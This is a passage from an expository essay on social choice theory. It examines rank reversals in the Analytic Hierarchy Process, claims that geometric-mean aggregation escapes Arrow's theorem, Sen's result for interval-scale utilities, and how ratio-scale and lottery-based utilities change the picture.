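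Kang and Stam's own method, PAHAP, compares each pair across all criteria before it computes any overall scores. It converts a ratio of a on each criterion to a/(1 + a) in favour of the first option, then takes the weighted average across criteria. They show that this prevents reversals under certain consistency conditions. But the pairwise results can form a cycle even when the judgments on every criterion are consistent. Suppose the options rank on three equally important criteria as they did for Condorcet's three voters, with scores of 9, 3 and 1 on each. The ratios of A to B are then 3, 1/9 and 3, which convert to 0.75, 0.1 and 0.75. Their average is 0.53, so A beats B, and by the same calculation B beats C and C beats A. Any overall scores must contradict at least one of these results.

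### Intensifying every judgment

Rankings can also change when the options stay the same and the judge makes every preference stronger or weaker in the same proportion. In *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, Calvo and Mazurek (2026) represent this by raising every ratio to the same power k, which keeps the direction of every preference. If k is 2, a ratio of 2 becomes 4 and a ratio of 3 becomes 9.

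The question matters in practice because analysts often have to choose the numbers themselves. In one of Calvo and Mazurek's examples, NASA compared possible features of a space station in lunar orbit and recorded only wins and ties. In its manual, each win counts as a ratio of 2. For the first six features, the eigenvector method then ranks trash removal third and a table fourth, with a CR of 0.08. If each win counts as 6, the two swap places.

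The row geometric mean does not have this problem. Raising every ratio to the power k raises the product of each row to the same power, so the order of the products stays the same. The eigenvector method avoids the problem when the judgments are consistent or there are only three options, but can have it otherwise. In another of Calvo and Mazurek's examples, option 1 beats option 5, option 5 beats options 2, 3 and 4, and all other pairs tie. If a win counts as 2, option 5 comes first, by 0.26 to 0.24. If it counts as 9, option 1 comes first, by 0.42 to 0.32. The eigenvector method multiplies the ratio for each win by the weight of the beaten option. Stronger wins increase the gap between option 5 and the three options it beats, until one win over option 5 is worth more than three wins over the others. Under the row geometric mean, option 5 comes first in both cases.

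*Revenue allocation in Formula One* (Petróczy and Csató, 2019) proposes sharing prize money according to how often each team's cars finish ahead of another's, with a power that controls how unequal the shares are. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) describes a rank reversal in this scheme. With the eigenvector method and the 2014 results, McLaren earns less than Williams if the power is below 1.5 and more if it is above. The row geometric mean gives them equal shares at every power.

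To estimate how common such changes are, Calvo and Mazurek generated 5,000 random sets of judgments for each number of options. Each pair had an equal chance of a win, a loss or a tie. They counted a win as 2, then as each whole number from 3 to 9, and checked whether the eigenvector ranking ever changed. In a second experiment, they gave each win its own random ratio between 1.2 and 9, then squared all the ratios.

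| Options | Ranking changes, equal wins | Top option changes, equal wins | Ranking changes, varied wins | Top option changes, varied wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 6.8% | 37.9% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 10.6% | 61.3% | 16.6% |
| 7 | 79.6% | 12.1% | 78.7% | 20.2% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 13.9% | 89.3% | 23.0% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 15.5% | 94.8% | 24.5% |

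Most of these changes don't affect the winner. The first two columns of results also count a ranking as changed if any of seven intensified versions differs from the original. All four columns come from random judgments, and real judges are much more consistent, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in practice.

Calvo and Mazurek also report that passing Saaty's test offers little protection against changes in ranking. In the first experiment, 94.2% of the matrices with nine options and a CR below 0.1 changed their ranking. The test was easy to pass, however, because they calculated CR with every win counted as 2. On such a mild scale, 72.5% of the random matrices with nine options passed. In the second experiment, none of the 5,000 matrices with seven options had a CR below 0.1. The simulations show that a low CR does not guarantee a stable ranking, but they provide little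 evidence about careful judges who use the whole scale.

### Comparison with Arrow's condition

IIA concerns only rankings. The judge's ranking of the three options stayed the same when a13 fell from 12 to 1.2, and uniform intensification doesn't change the direction of any preference either. If the preferences are transitive, neither change alters the rankings that Arrow's rules take as input, so no such rule could produce these reversals.

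Ratio independence requires that the ranking of two options depend only on that pair's own ratios. The row geometric mean violates this condition when judgments are inconsistent, because lowering a13 reverses options 1 and 2 while their own ratio stays at 2. Intensification changes the ratio for every pair that is not tied, so a reversal between two such options does not by itself violate the condition. A method can therefore be immune to intensification and still let third options affect a pair's ranking, as the row geometric mean does.

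Belton and Gear's example changes the set of options, which IIA does not cover. But it can be restated with four options throughout and the three criteria treated as voters. If D scores 1 on every criterion, B finishes ahead of A. If D scores 9, 1 and 9, A finishes ahead of B. The ratio of A to B on each criterion is the same in both cases, so the AHP's usual procedure violates both IIA and ratio independence even when all the judgments are consistent. Defending this reversal, as Saaty does, means giving up independence, which Borda's rule also violates.

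## Combining a group's ratio judgments by the geometric mean

Saaty defended rank reversals within the AHP, but he and his colleagues claim that one way of combining a group's ratios satisfies independence and Arrow's other conditions. In the strongest version of this claim, Saaty (2013) says that if people give ratios instead of rankings and the group takes the geometric mean of their ratios for each pair, the resulting rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, so "we have a possibility theorem". He adds that the result appeared in a journal where Arrow was an editor.

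Peniwati worked out the argument in 1996, and Saaty and Vargas returned to the subject in *The Possibility of Group Welfare Functions* (2005). Peniwati's main result is correct, but it relies on a weaker independence condition than Arrow's.

### The rule and its conditions

Suppose that each of m judges fills in a comparison matrix. The group's ratio for options i and j is

g_ij = the mth root of the product of the judges' ratios a_ij,

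and the group prefers i to j if g_ij is greater than 1. Peniwati first assumes that every judge is consistent. Multiplying the equations a_ij × a_jk = a_ik over all the judges gives g_ij × g_jk = g_ik. The group's matrix is therefore consistent too, and its preferences are transitive.

Unanimity holds because a product of numbers greater than 1 is greater than 1. Ratio independence holds because g_ij depends only on the judges' ratios for i and j.

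Peniwati's proof fails on the remaining condition, non-dictatorship. It treats a judge as a dictator if that judge's ratio for every pair equals the group's. Such a judge's ratios must also equal the geometric mean of everyone else's. Peniwati excludes the case where all the judges give the same ratio by assuming that all judgments differ. Peniwati then dismisses every other case by arguing that a dictator must belong to the group, and the mean of the other judges leaves the dictator out.

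But a member of a group can agree with the average of the others, as in this example:

| | a12 | a23 | a13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Group | 4 | 1 | 4 |

All three judges are consistent, no two of them give the same ratio for any pair, and judge 2's matrix is identical to the group's. This match does not make judge 2 a dictator in Arrow's sense, because a dictator's strict preferences become the group's in every profile.

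A simpler argument proves that no judge is a dictator, as the theorem requires. Any judge could find option 1 twice as good as option 2 while everyone else finds option 2 three times as good as option 1. The product of the ratios of option 1 to option 2 is then 2/3 with one other judge and smaller with more, so the group prefers option 2. This argument doesn't assume that everyone's judgments differ, an assumption that would exclude every profile in which two people agree.

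### Condorcet's voters with weights

Suppose Condorcet's three voters can now express strength of preference, and each gives weights of 4, 2 and 1 to their first, second and third choices. Each voter's ratios are then consistent. The group's ratio of A to B is the cube root of the ratio between the product of A's three weights and the product of B's, so the products are enough to rank the options. The table also shows what happens if one voter gives 9, 3 and 1 instead.

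| Who gives 9, 3, 1 | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 8 | 8 | three-way tie |
| Voter 1 (A, B, C) | 18 | 12 | 8 | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 (B, C, A) | 8 | 18 | 12 | B, C, A |
| Voter 3 (C, A, B) | 12 | 8 | 18 | C, A, B |

With equal weights, the cycle becomes a tie. When one voter uses larger ratios, the group adopts that voter's ranking.

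The voters' rankings are the same in every row, but the group prefers A to B when voter 1 gives the larger ratios and B to A when voter 2 does. Arrow's IIA forbids this because no voter's preference between A and B has changed, but ratio independence allows it because the ratios have. From the second row to the third, voter 1's ratio of A to B falls from 3 to 2, and voter 2's ratio of B to A rises from 4 to 9.

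The difference is easy to miss because Peniwati's paper states the two conditions in almost the same words. Both concern profiles that are "equal" on a pair of options. In the statement of Arrow's theorem, this means that each person ranks the pair the same way in both profiles, while in Peniwati's own theorem it means that each person gives the same ratio in both. *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty 1999) describes a still weaker form of independence. If everyone prefers A to B in each of two sets of options, the group must prefer A to B in both, which already follows from unanimity.

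The possibility theorem therefore does not contradict Arrow's. An Arrow rule assigns one group ranking to each preference profile, but here the same profile leads to four different results. To make the geometric mean an Arrow rule, we must fix the ratios that go with each ranking. Suppose each voter's first, second and third choices always get weights of 4, 2 and 1. The product of an option's weights is then 2 raised to the option's total score when each voter gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Ranking options by that score is Borda's rule, which violates IIA.

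If every preference is given the same ratio, including the preference for first over third, Condorcet's voters produce a cycle whatever the size of that ratio, as they did earlier with a ratio of 2. The cycle returns because these ratios are inconsistent. If voters give consistent weights of M², M and 1, the result is Borda's ranking for any M greater than 1. Large ratios alone therefore don't bring back the cycle, although Saaty and Vargas write that Arrow's theorem returns as the ratios tend to infinity, because an infinite ratio shows only which option a person prefers.

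In *A Ratio Scale Metric and the Compatibility of Ratio Scales*, Saaty argues more modestly that Arrow's result is "not as impossible as claimed" if people tolerate small differences between their own rankings and the group's. To measure how far two sets of weights w and u differ, he proposes averaging (w_i/w_j) × (u_j/u_i) over all i and j. This index equals 1 when the weights are proportional, and Saaty suggests accepting values up to 1.10. For weights of 4, 2 and 1 against a three-way tie, the index is 1.36, so none of Condorcet's voters would accept the tie under that limit. The proposal works better when preferences are mild or similar. It also addresses a different problem from Arrow's, since he never required the group's ranking to agree with everyone's.

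### When judges are slightly inconsistent

The proof of transitivity needs exact consistency. Suppose that Condorcet's voters each give a ratio of 2 between neighbouring options in their ranking, but rate their first choice only three times as good as their third, instead of the four times that exact consistency requires. Each voter's judgments have a CR below 0.01. The product of the voters' ratios of A to B is 2 × 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, so the group prefers A to B by a ratio of 1.10. By the same calculation, it prefers B to C and C to A. If the voters answer 5 instead of 3, the product is 4/5 and the cycle runs in the opposite direction.

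Peniwati avoids such cycles in a second theorem by redefining a judge's preference. A judge now prefers i to j if the weights derived from the whole matrix rank i higher. The method raises the matrix to a power p, which combines the judgments along all chains of p comparisons. As p grows, the order of the rows becomes the same as the order of Saaty's eigenvector weights. The group's ratio for i and j is then the geometric mean of the judges' weight ratios w_i/w_j.

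Weight ratios are always consistent, so the second theorem is the first applied to a new set of matrices. It holds however inconsistent the original judgments were, and even a judge whose answers form a cycle gets a ranking. Peniwati's corollary extends the theorem to matrices with a CR above 0.1. This step therefore doesn't require the "appropriate consistency levels" mentioned in the paper's abstract.

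The drawback is that independence now holds for the weights but not for the judgments. In the following example, judge 2 is consistent and judge 1 changes only the comparison between options 1 and 3.

| | Judge 1: a12, a23, a13 | Judge 2: a12, a23, a13 | Judge 1's w1/w2 | Judge 2's w1/w2 | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 2, 3 | 1/2, 4, 2 | 1.82 | 0.50 | option 2 |
| After | 2, 2, 9 | 1/2, 4, 2 | 2.62 | 0.50 | option 1 |

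Neither judge changes their ranking or ratio for options 1 and 2. Both pass Saaty's test before and after, and each judge's weights agree with all of that judge's preferences. Yet the group's order reverses, which breaks IIA and ratio independence for the original judgments.

Unanimity can fail in the same way. One judge in the previous section gave the ratios a12 = 1.2, a23 = 2 and a13 = 1.2, and so preferred option 1 to option 2, but the weights put option 2 first. If everyone in a group gives these answers, they all prefer option 1 to option 2, yet the group ranks option 2 higher. Under Peniwati's theorem, this still respects unanimity, because everyone's weights favour option 2. That is reasonable if the weights express a person's preference better than the person's direct answer does, which they may when only one judgment is out of line. But a critic could fairly object that the method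 has replaced the preferences it was supposed to combine.

Barbieri, Boccuto and Vitale (2021), in *Algebraic structures for pairwise comparison matrices*, state more carefully which conditions hold for which judgments. They extend *Reformulating Arrow's Conditions in Terms of Cardinal Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, an earlier work by Cavallo, D'Apuzzo and Vitale. Their independence condition explicitly requires equal entries for the options concerned, so it is a form of ratio independence.

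If the output is only a merged matrix, averaging meets their versions of unanimity and independence for any judgments, which is possible because they do not require the merged matrix to be transitive. If the output is a set of scores, they prove unanimity for weakly consistent matrices. A judge's matrix is weakly consistent if, whenever the judge prefers i to j, i also does better than j against every other option, and tied options do equally well against every other option. Independence is guaranteed only for fully consistent matrices. Both judges in the last table gave weakly consistent matrices, but the group result still violated independence.

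### Merging judgments or weights

A group can merge its judgments and then derive weights, or derive each person's weights and then merge those. The row geometric mean gives the same result either way, because both procedures multiply the same numbers and take the same roots. The eigenvector method can give different results when judgments are inconsistent.

Pérez and Mokotoff found an example in which one option has the highest eigenvector weight for every judge but not in the merged matrix. *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited* (2017) gives a smallest possible example and traces the problem to how the eigenvector method treats reversed judgments. Replacing every ratio in a judge's matrix with its reciprocal should reverse the ranking, but the eigenvector ranking does not always reverse.

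*Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (Csató, 2017) explains how merging judgments can lose a preference that every judge's weights support. Suppose that two judges give ratios that are exact reciprocals of each other, but a method ranks option 1 above option 2 for both. The merged ratios all equal 1, so any method that ignores the options' labels must rank the options equally.

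Csató also gives an example with six options in which adding an indifferent judge reverses the order of options 2 and 4. Suppose one judge counts every win as 4. The eigenvector method then gives option 4 a weight of 0.130 and option 2 a weight of 0.127. If a second judge is indifferent between all the options, the geometric mean turns each 4 into the square root of 4 × 1, which is 2. The weights become 0.132 for option 4 and 0.143 for option 2.

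The example is extreme because its judgments are too inconsistent to pass Saaty's test. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) present this sensitivity to uniformly stronger preferences as a new type of rank reversal, but Csató takes the example from a 1993 paper.

Csató proves that the row geometric mean is the only ranking method that meets three conditions. The method must ignore the labels of the options. If i is at least level with j, an increase in i's ratio to j must put i strictly ahead. When the judges' matrices are merged, the method must also preserve any order that all the judges' derived rankings support. This is a good reason for groups that merge judgments to prefer the row geometric mean, but the last condition is about derived rankings, so it doesn't guarantee that the group will respect a preference that everyone stated directly.

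### Several criteria

Peniwati's theorems treat each criterion separately. In an AHP decision, the group must also combine the criteria, and unanimity can then fail even when every judgment is consistent. *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) gives an example with two options, three judges and three equally important criteria. With two options, each matrix contains a single judgment, so inconsistency is impossible.

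On the first criterion, judges 1 and 2 find the second option twice as good as the first, while judge 3 finds the first 99 times as good as the second. The geometric mean of the three ratios is 2.91 in favour of the first option, so judge 3 outweighs the other two. The second criterion is similar, except that judge 2 has the extreme view. On the third criterion, all three judges find the second option nine times as good as the first.

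If the extreme ratio is 99 on both criteria, the first option's final scores are 0.26 for judge 1 and 0.47 for each of the others, so all three prefer the second option. But if the group merges the judgments before combining the criteria, the first option scores 0.53 and wins.

Forman and Peniwati reply that the right procedure depends on the group. They argue that if members pool their judgments and act as one new individual, their separate final preferences and unanimity are irrelevant. If members have their own values, the group should merge their final scores, which preserves unanimity.

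This distinction is sensible, but it does not support the claim that the AHP meets all of Arrow's conditions. Merging judgments can violate unanimity. Merging final scores avoids that problem but, under the AHP's usual procedure, brings back the dependence on third options described in the previous section.

### Why the geometric mean

In 1983, the mathematician János Aczél and Saaty proved that a few conditions single out the geometric mean as the way to merge ratios for one pair of options. Saaty's 1999 paper lists the conditions for a function f that turns the judges' ratios x_1, …, x_n into a group ratio:

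- **Separability:** f combines g(x_1), …, g(x_n), where g is the same function for every judge, through an operation that is continuous, associative and cancellative. Associativity means that the grouping of the terms does not matter. Cancellation means that changing one term always changes the result.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone gives the ratio x, the group's ratio is x.
- **Homogeneity:** if everyone's ratio becomes u times as large, so does the group's.
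- **Reciprocity:** replacing every ratio with its reciprocal replaces the group's ratio with its reciprocal.

The first three conditions leave only the geometric mean and the power means. A power mean raises the ratios to some power γ other than 0, averages the results, and takes the γth root. The ordinary average is the case γ = 1. Reciprocity excludes all the power means. For example, if one judge finds A twice as good as B and another finds it half as good, the ordinary average of the ratios of A to B is 1.25. The average ratio of B to A is also 1.25, so each option appears better than the other.

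The same contradiction arises for any γ. If u and v are two judges' ratios raised to the power γ, reciprocity requires the average of u and v times the average of 1/u and 1/v to equal 1. That product is (2 + u/v + v/u)/4, which is greater than 1 unless u and v are equal. If we use geometric means instead of averages, the product is always 1.

Saaty's 2013 article describes the geometric mean as the only way to combine reciprocal judgments into a reciprocal group judgment. That is true only under further conditions, of which separability matters most. With an odd number of judges, the median ratio satisfies unanimity, homogeneity and reciprocity, but not separability. It ignores extreme answers, so the judge in Forman and Peniwati's example who gave a ratio of 99 could not outweigh the other two. But it follows the majority on each pair. If Condorcet's voters give weights of 4, 2 and 1 to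 their first, second and third choices, their ratios of A to B are 2, 1/4 and 2, so the median is 2. The median ratios of B to C and of C to A are also 2, so the group preferences again form a cycle.

The theorem also deals with only one pair at a time. It takes each group ratio to be a function of the judges' ratios for that pair, so it assumes ratio independence rather than proving it.

### Whether "three times better" means the same for everyone

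Using the same function g for every judge means that "three times better" has the same effect whoever gives the answer. This assumes that ratios are interpersonally comparable. People need not share a unit, because doubling all of one person's weights leaves that person's ratios unchanged. Comparable ratios are still a stronger requirement than cardinal utilities impose, since with cardinal utilities only differences in utility have a meaningful relative size.

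This assumption matters in the weighted Condorcet example, where a voter who gives weights of 9, 3 and 1 has the same effect as about 1.58 voters who give 4, 2 and 1, because 3 is about 2 to the power 1.58. That voter may care more about the outcome or may simply use larger numbers. The rule must treat both cases alike because the weights are the same.

Peniwati quotes Arrow's statement of the theorem, which begins "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility", but then explains this as a requirement that the group's preference between two alternatives depend only on individuals' preferences between them. That requirement is independence, a separate condition. A rule can use only people's ratios for A and B and still compare how strongly different people feel about them, as the geometric mean does. The possibility theorem avoids Arrow's result partly by allowing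 a comparison that Arrow excluded.

The assumption is much easier to defend when the judges estimate a physical quantity. Saaty (2013) describes an experiment in which judges compared the brightness of four identical chairs at 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a light. Their weights came close to those predicted by the inverse square law. "Three times as bright" has a definite meaning, so averaging several people's estimates is a reasonable way to reduce error. A light meter could identify a judge who habitually exaggerates, but there is no similar way to tell whether one person's "three times better" expresses a stronger preference than another's.

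A judge may also exaggerate deliberately. On Saaty's scale, one answer of 9 outweighs three opposing answers of 2, because the product of the three is only 8. Someone who cares about the result therefore has a reason to use the ends of the scale.

Aczél and the mathematician Claudi Alsina extended the 1983 theorem to judges with unequal influence. The group gives judge k's ratio a positive exponent q_k before multiplying the ratios, and these exponents, or weights, add up to 1. Saaty recommends giving more weight to people who know more, and allows giving more weight to people with more power. The weights could in principle also correct for people who use larger numbers, but only if someone knows how much to correct.

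Forman and Peniwati ask who should set the weights. Saaty suggests deriving them from another AHP hierarchy, with factors such as expertise and experience, but somebody must supply the judgments for that hierarchy too. If the group members supply them, those judgments also need weights. Forman and Peniwati mention equal weights as one way to stop the regress, which again makes everyone's "three times better" count the same.

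## Cardinal utilities that cannot be compared between people

The geometric mean counts everyone's "three times better" equally. Suppose instead that a group knows how strong each member's preferences are relative to that member's other preferences, but not relative to anyone else's. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds in this case if each person's utilities form an interval scale, like temperatures in degrees Celsius. His theorem is the main objection to the view that cardinal methods are exempt from Arrow's theorem, but it does not cover every kind of cardinal information. The most important exception is ratios.

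### Sen's framework

Sen replaces the list of rankings that Arrow's rules take as input with a list of utility functions, one for each person, which assign a number to every option. The output is still a group ranking. Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship keep their meaning, with "prefers x to y" now read as "gives x the higher number". Independence becomes weaker. It now requires the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles only if each person's utilities for x and for y are the same in both.

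These conditions alone are easy to satisfy, for instance by adding up everyone's utilities. The trouble is that some features of the numbers may mean nothing. In the following example, the second calculation expresses person 2's utilities in units a tenth as large:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 |
| Person 2, smaller units | 10 | 20 |
| New sum | 15 | 23 |

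The group now prefers B, although neither person has changed their mind. If nobody can say which unit is right for person 2, the sum has no clear meaning.

Sen therefore added an invariance condition, which specifies the changes to the utility numbers that must not affect the group's ranking. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes this as sorting utility profiles into classes, with profiles that contain the same information in the same class. A rule must treat all the profiles in a class alike.

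On an interval scale, the unit and the zero are both arbitrary. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. A rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 degrees on either scale, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If utilities form interval scales and there is no interpersonal comparability, the group's ranking must stay the same when each person's utilities change from

u_i to α_i × u_i + β_i, where α_i is positive.

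The factor α_i and the constant β_i can differ from person to person, because nothing ties one person's scale to another's.

### Why interval scales leave Arrow's conclusion intact

If each person has the same ranking of A and B in two utility profiles, u and v, then each person's utilities for A and B in u can be converted to those in v by multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant. For anyone who prefers one option to the other, the factor is the gap between the two utilities in v divided by the gap in u, which is positive because both gaps have the same sign. For example, if person 1's utilities for A and B are (5, 3) in u and (100, 1) in v, the factor is 99/2 = 49.5 and the constant is 100 − 49.5 × 5 = −147.5. For someone who is indifferent in both profiles, adding a constant is enough.

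Now apply each person's factor and constant to all of that person's utilities in u, including those for other options. Call the result w.

- By invariance, the group's ranking is the same in w as in u.
- Everyone's utilities for A and B are the same in w as in v, so by independence, the group ranks A and B the same way in w and v.

The group therefore ranks A and B the same way in u and v. We assumed only that each person *orders* A and B the same way in both profiles, so the rule satisfies Arrow's original IIA. This holds for every pair, so two profiles with the same individual rankings always produce the same group ranking. The rule is therefore of the kind Arrow studied, and if it satisfies weak Pareto, it has a dictator.

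Interval utilities contain more information than rankings. If someone's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, the gap between A and B is 40% of the gap between A and C, whatever the unit and zero. But Roberts points out that such a comparison within one person needs at least three options, and independence requires the group to rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two. Sen commented that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" (quoted in Baccelli 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*).

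One objection to the proof is that the change from (5, 3) to (100, 1) might be real, since person 1 may have come to care much more about A. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that Sen's framework cannot distinguish a change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale that measures it. In their example, two people have utilities of (40, 70) under x and (50, 50) under y, and society prefers x because the sum is higher. Everyone's well-being then falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), and society now prefers y because someone has fallen below an acceptable minimum. If we halve the unit of measurement, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). Independence then requires society to prefer x again, although changing the unit made no one better off.

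Morreau and Weymark therefore include the scales in the input and apply independence only when the scales are the same. This correction is sound and allows many more rules, but a group that adds up utilities on fixed scales still has to decide how much a unit on person 1's scale is worth on person 2's.

### Why ratio scales behave differently

A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. For example, converting metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, without adding a constant. If each person's utilities form a ratio scale, the group's ranking must stay the same when u_i changes to α_i × u_i.

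Sen's proof then fails at the start, because no single factor turns (6, 2) into (100, 99). Multiplying two numbers by the same factor preserves their ratio, which is 3 for the first pair and about 1.01 for the second. The ratio between two options' utilities is meaningful without reference to any third option, so independence allows the group to use it.

This makes product rules possible. Such a rule ranks A above B if

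u_1(A)^q_1 × … × u_n(A)^q_n

is greater than the same product for B, where the exponents q_i are fixed. Multiplying person 1's utilities by α_1 multiplies both products by α_1^q_1, which leaves the comparison unchanged. With equal exponents, this is the geometric mean rule. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, show that when all utilities are positive, product rules are the only continuous ones that respect weak Pareto. Continuity means that tiny changes in utility cannot abruptly reverse a strict group preference.

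Saaty's school therefore has a better case than defenders of cardinal methods in general. The AHP's weights are positive and represent ratios, so Sen's theorem does not apply to them directly. But this defence assumes that people's preferences really have a zero, and the choice of zero can change the result. Suppose person 1's utilities for A and B are 4 and 2, and person 2's are 1 and 3. Multiplying the two people's utilities gives 4 for A and 6 for B, so B wins. If person 2's zero were ten points lower, person 2's utilities would be 11 and 13, the products would be 44 and 26, and A would win. "Twice as good" has no definite meaning without a zero. Weight and brightness have natural zeros, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a house to have zero value.

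One way to justify a zero is to show that the things measured can be added together, as the lengths of two rods can when the rods are laid end to end. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel studies what would follow if well-being were additive in this way, so that, for example, two successive episodes in a person's life were worth the sum of their separate values. Nebel considers it an open question whether well-being is additive.

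Even if it does, well-being can presumably be negative, unlike length. Weymark and Tsui show that if utilities can be positive or negative, every continuous rule that respects weak Pareto is a dictatorship. Nebel shows that even without continuity, no such rule treats everyone alike. The case of two people is easy to prove. If only utilities matter and both people count the same, the group must be indifferent between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Doubling person 1's utilities and halving person 2's gives (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5), so the group must be indifferent between these too. But both people are better off with (2, −0.5) than with (1, −1), and both are worse off with (−2, 0.5) than with (−1, 1). By weak Pareto and transitivity, the group must prefer (2, −0.5) to (−2, 0.5), which is a contradiction. The geometric mean avoids this problem only if no option gives anyone negative utility.

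The defence also assumes that everyone uses ratios in the same way. The voter who gave weights of 9, 3 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1 in effect raised them to a power. If the group cannot tell whether this reflects stronger feelings or just a liking for larger numbers, its ranking should not change when someone's utilities go from u_i to α_i × u_i^γ_i, where γ_i is also positive. A change of this form does link (6, 2) to (100, 99): raise both numbers to the power 0.00915 and multiply by about 98.4. In logarithms, the change is

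ln u_i to γ_i × ln u_i + ln α_i,

which is a change of interval scale. Sen's proof then applies to the logarithms, and the result is again a dictator. The possibility theorem for ratios therefore depends on ruling out personal differences in how people use numbers.

### Utilities from choices between lotteries

The standard way to measure strength of preference comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It assigns a utility of 1 to a person's best option and 0 to the worst. If the person is indifferent between getting option B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best option and a 30% chance of the worst, B's utility is 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, so these utilities form an interval scale.

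Sen's theorem doesn't automatically cover lotteries. It assumes that people can have any utility function, whereas the utility of a lottery must be the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) showed that the result also holds for lotteries, according to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017).

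The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's theorem would still hold if both the individuals and the group had utilities of this kind. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved a version of this for four or more options. Their independence condition applies to sets of options, not only pairs. If each person's preferences over the lotteries among the options in a set are the same in two profiles, the group's preferences over those lotteries must also be the same in both.

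For a set of two options, this condition is Arrow's IIA. Someone who prefers A to B prefers whichever lottery between the two gives the higher chance of A, so choices between these lotteries reveal only the order. For a set of three, choices between lotteries also reveal where the middle option lies between the other two, and the condition lets the group take this into account. Schmeidler and Kalai nevertheless conclude that the group must copy one person's utilities, apart from the choice of unit and zero.

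The theorem fails with three options because the independence condition then restricts only pairs. For example, a rule could scale person 1's utilities so that the best option has utility 1 and the worst 0, square the utility of the middle option, and use the results as the group's utilities. The group would share person 1's ranking but not the strength of those preferences. With a fourth option, this rule would violate independence, because the group's strengths of preference among three options could change with the utility of the fourth. Person 1 still dictates the ranking when there are three options, so this exception does not avoid Arrow's theorem.

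Published accounts disagree about whether Samuelson's conjecture requires continuity. Schmeidler and Kalai write in their abstract that the conjecture is true with an additional axiom of continuity and false without it. Brandl and Brandt write that Hylland pointed out in 1980 that the continuity assumption "is not required". Both statements can be true only if Hylland's other conditions differ from Schmeidler and Kalai's, for instance by requiring more respect for unanimous preferences. If the group respects weak Pareto, the disagreement does not affect the ranking of the original options, because the independence condition for pairs is then enough for Arrow's own proof, which does not use continuity. Continuity can then matter only for whether the group must also copy the dictator's strengths of preference.

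*Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* shows that, with a finite number of options, no continuous rule for combining such utilities both treats everyone alike and respects unanimity. This result does not assume independence, so giving up that condition would not avoid it. A group that keeps equal treatment and unanimity would have to accept that a tiny change in one person's preferences can sometimes cause a jump in the group's.

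### What comparability makes possible

The picture changes if some comparisons between people are meaningful. Roberts lists the rules that remain under different assumptions if a rule must also satisfy independence, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship:

| What can be compared between people | Rules that remain | If everyone counts alike |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Weighted sums of utility | The simple sum |
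| Levels of utility | The utility of one person in each option, chosen by identity or by position from best off to worst off | The utility of whoever holds a fixed position |

In the second row, a mild fairness requirement singles out the worst-off position. The group then prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

If both levels and gains are comparable, more rules are available, but they still have limits. Roberts describes a society that finds (10, 10) exactly as good as (8, 14). Since the common unit and zero are arbitrary, it must also find (10, 10) exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). The society therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot treat poverty differently from wealth, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility must not change its ranking.

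Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, gives a positive result that resembles the claims of Saaty's school. He rewrites Arrow's conditions with utilities in place of rankings and shows that many rules satisfy them. When the options have known consequences, any smooth formula for group utility works if raising one person's utility never lowers the group's, and if at least two people's utilities count. When consequences are uncertain and the inputs are expected utilities, the formula must be a weighted sum:

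u = k_1 × u_1 + … + k_n × u_n,

with no negative weights and at least two positive ones.

This does not contradict Sen, because Keeney imposes no invariance condition. His formulas take the utilities as given, and the weights must change if someone's utility scale changes. Keeney says that setting the weights requires interpersonal comparisons. Suppose a benevolent outsider sets them for two people whose utilities each run from 0 to 1. The outsider first decides whether it is better to raise person 1 from 0 to 1 or to do the same for person 2. If helping person 1 is better, the outsider then decides how large a gain for person 1 would be as good as the full gain for person 2. If the answer is 0.6, then the weights k_1 and k_2 must satisfy 0.6 × k_1 = k_2, and because they add up to 1, they are 0.625 and 0.375. If the group sets its own weights, its members must agree on these answers, and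 Keeney acknowledges that they may not.

He also points out a drawback of the weighted sum. Suppose one policy has an equal chance of giving utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and another has an equal chance of giving (1, 1) or (0, 0). Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 under both policies, so the weighted sum ranks the policies equally. But the second policy always gives the two people the same utility, and some would call it fairer.

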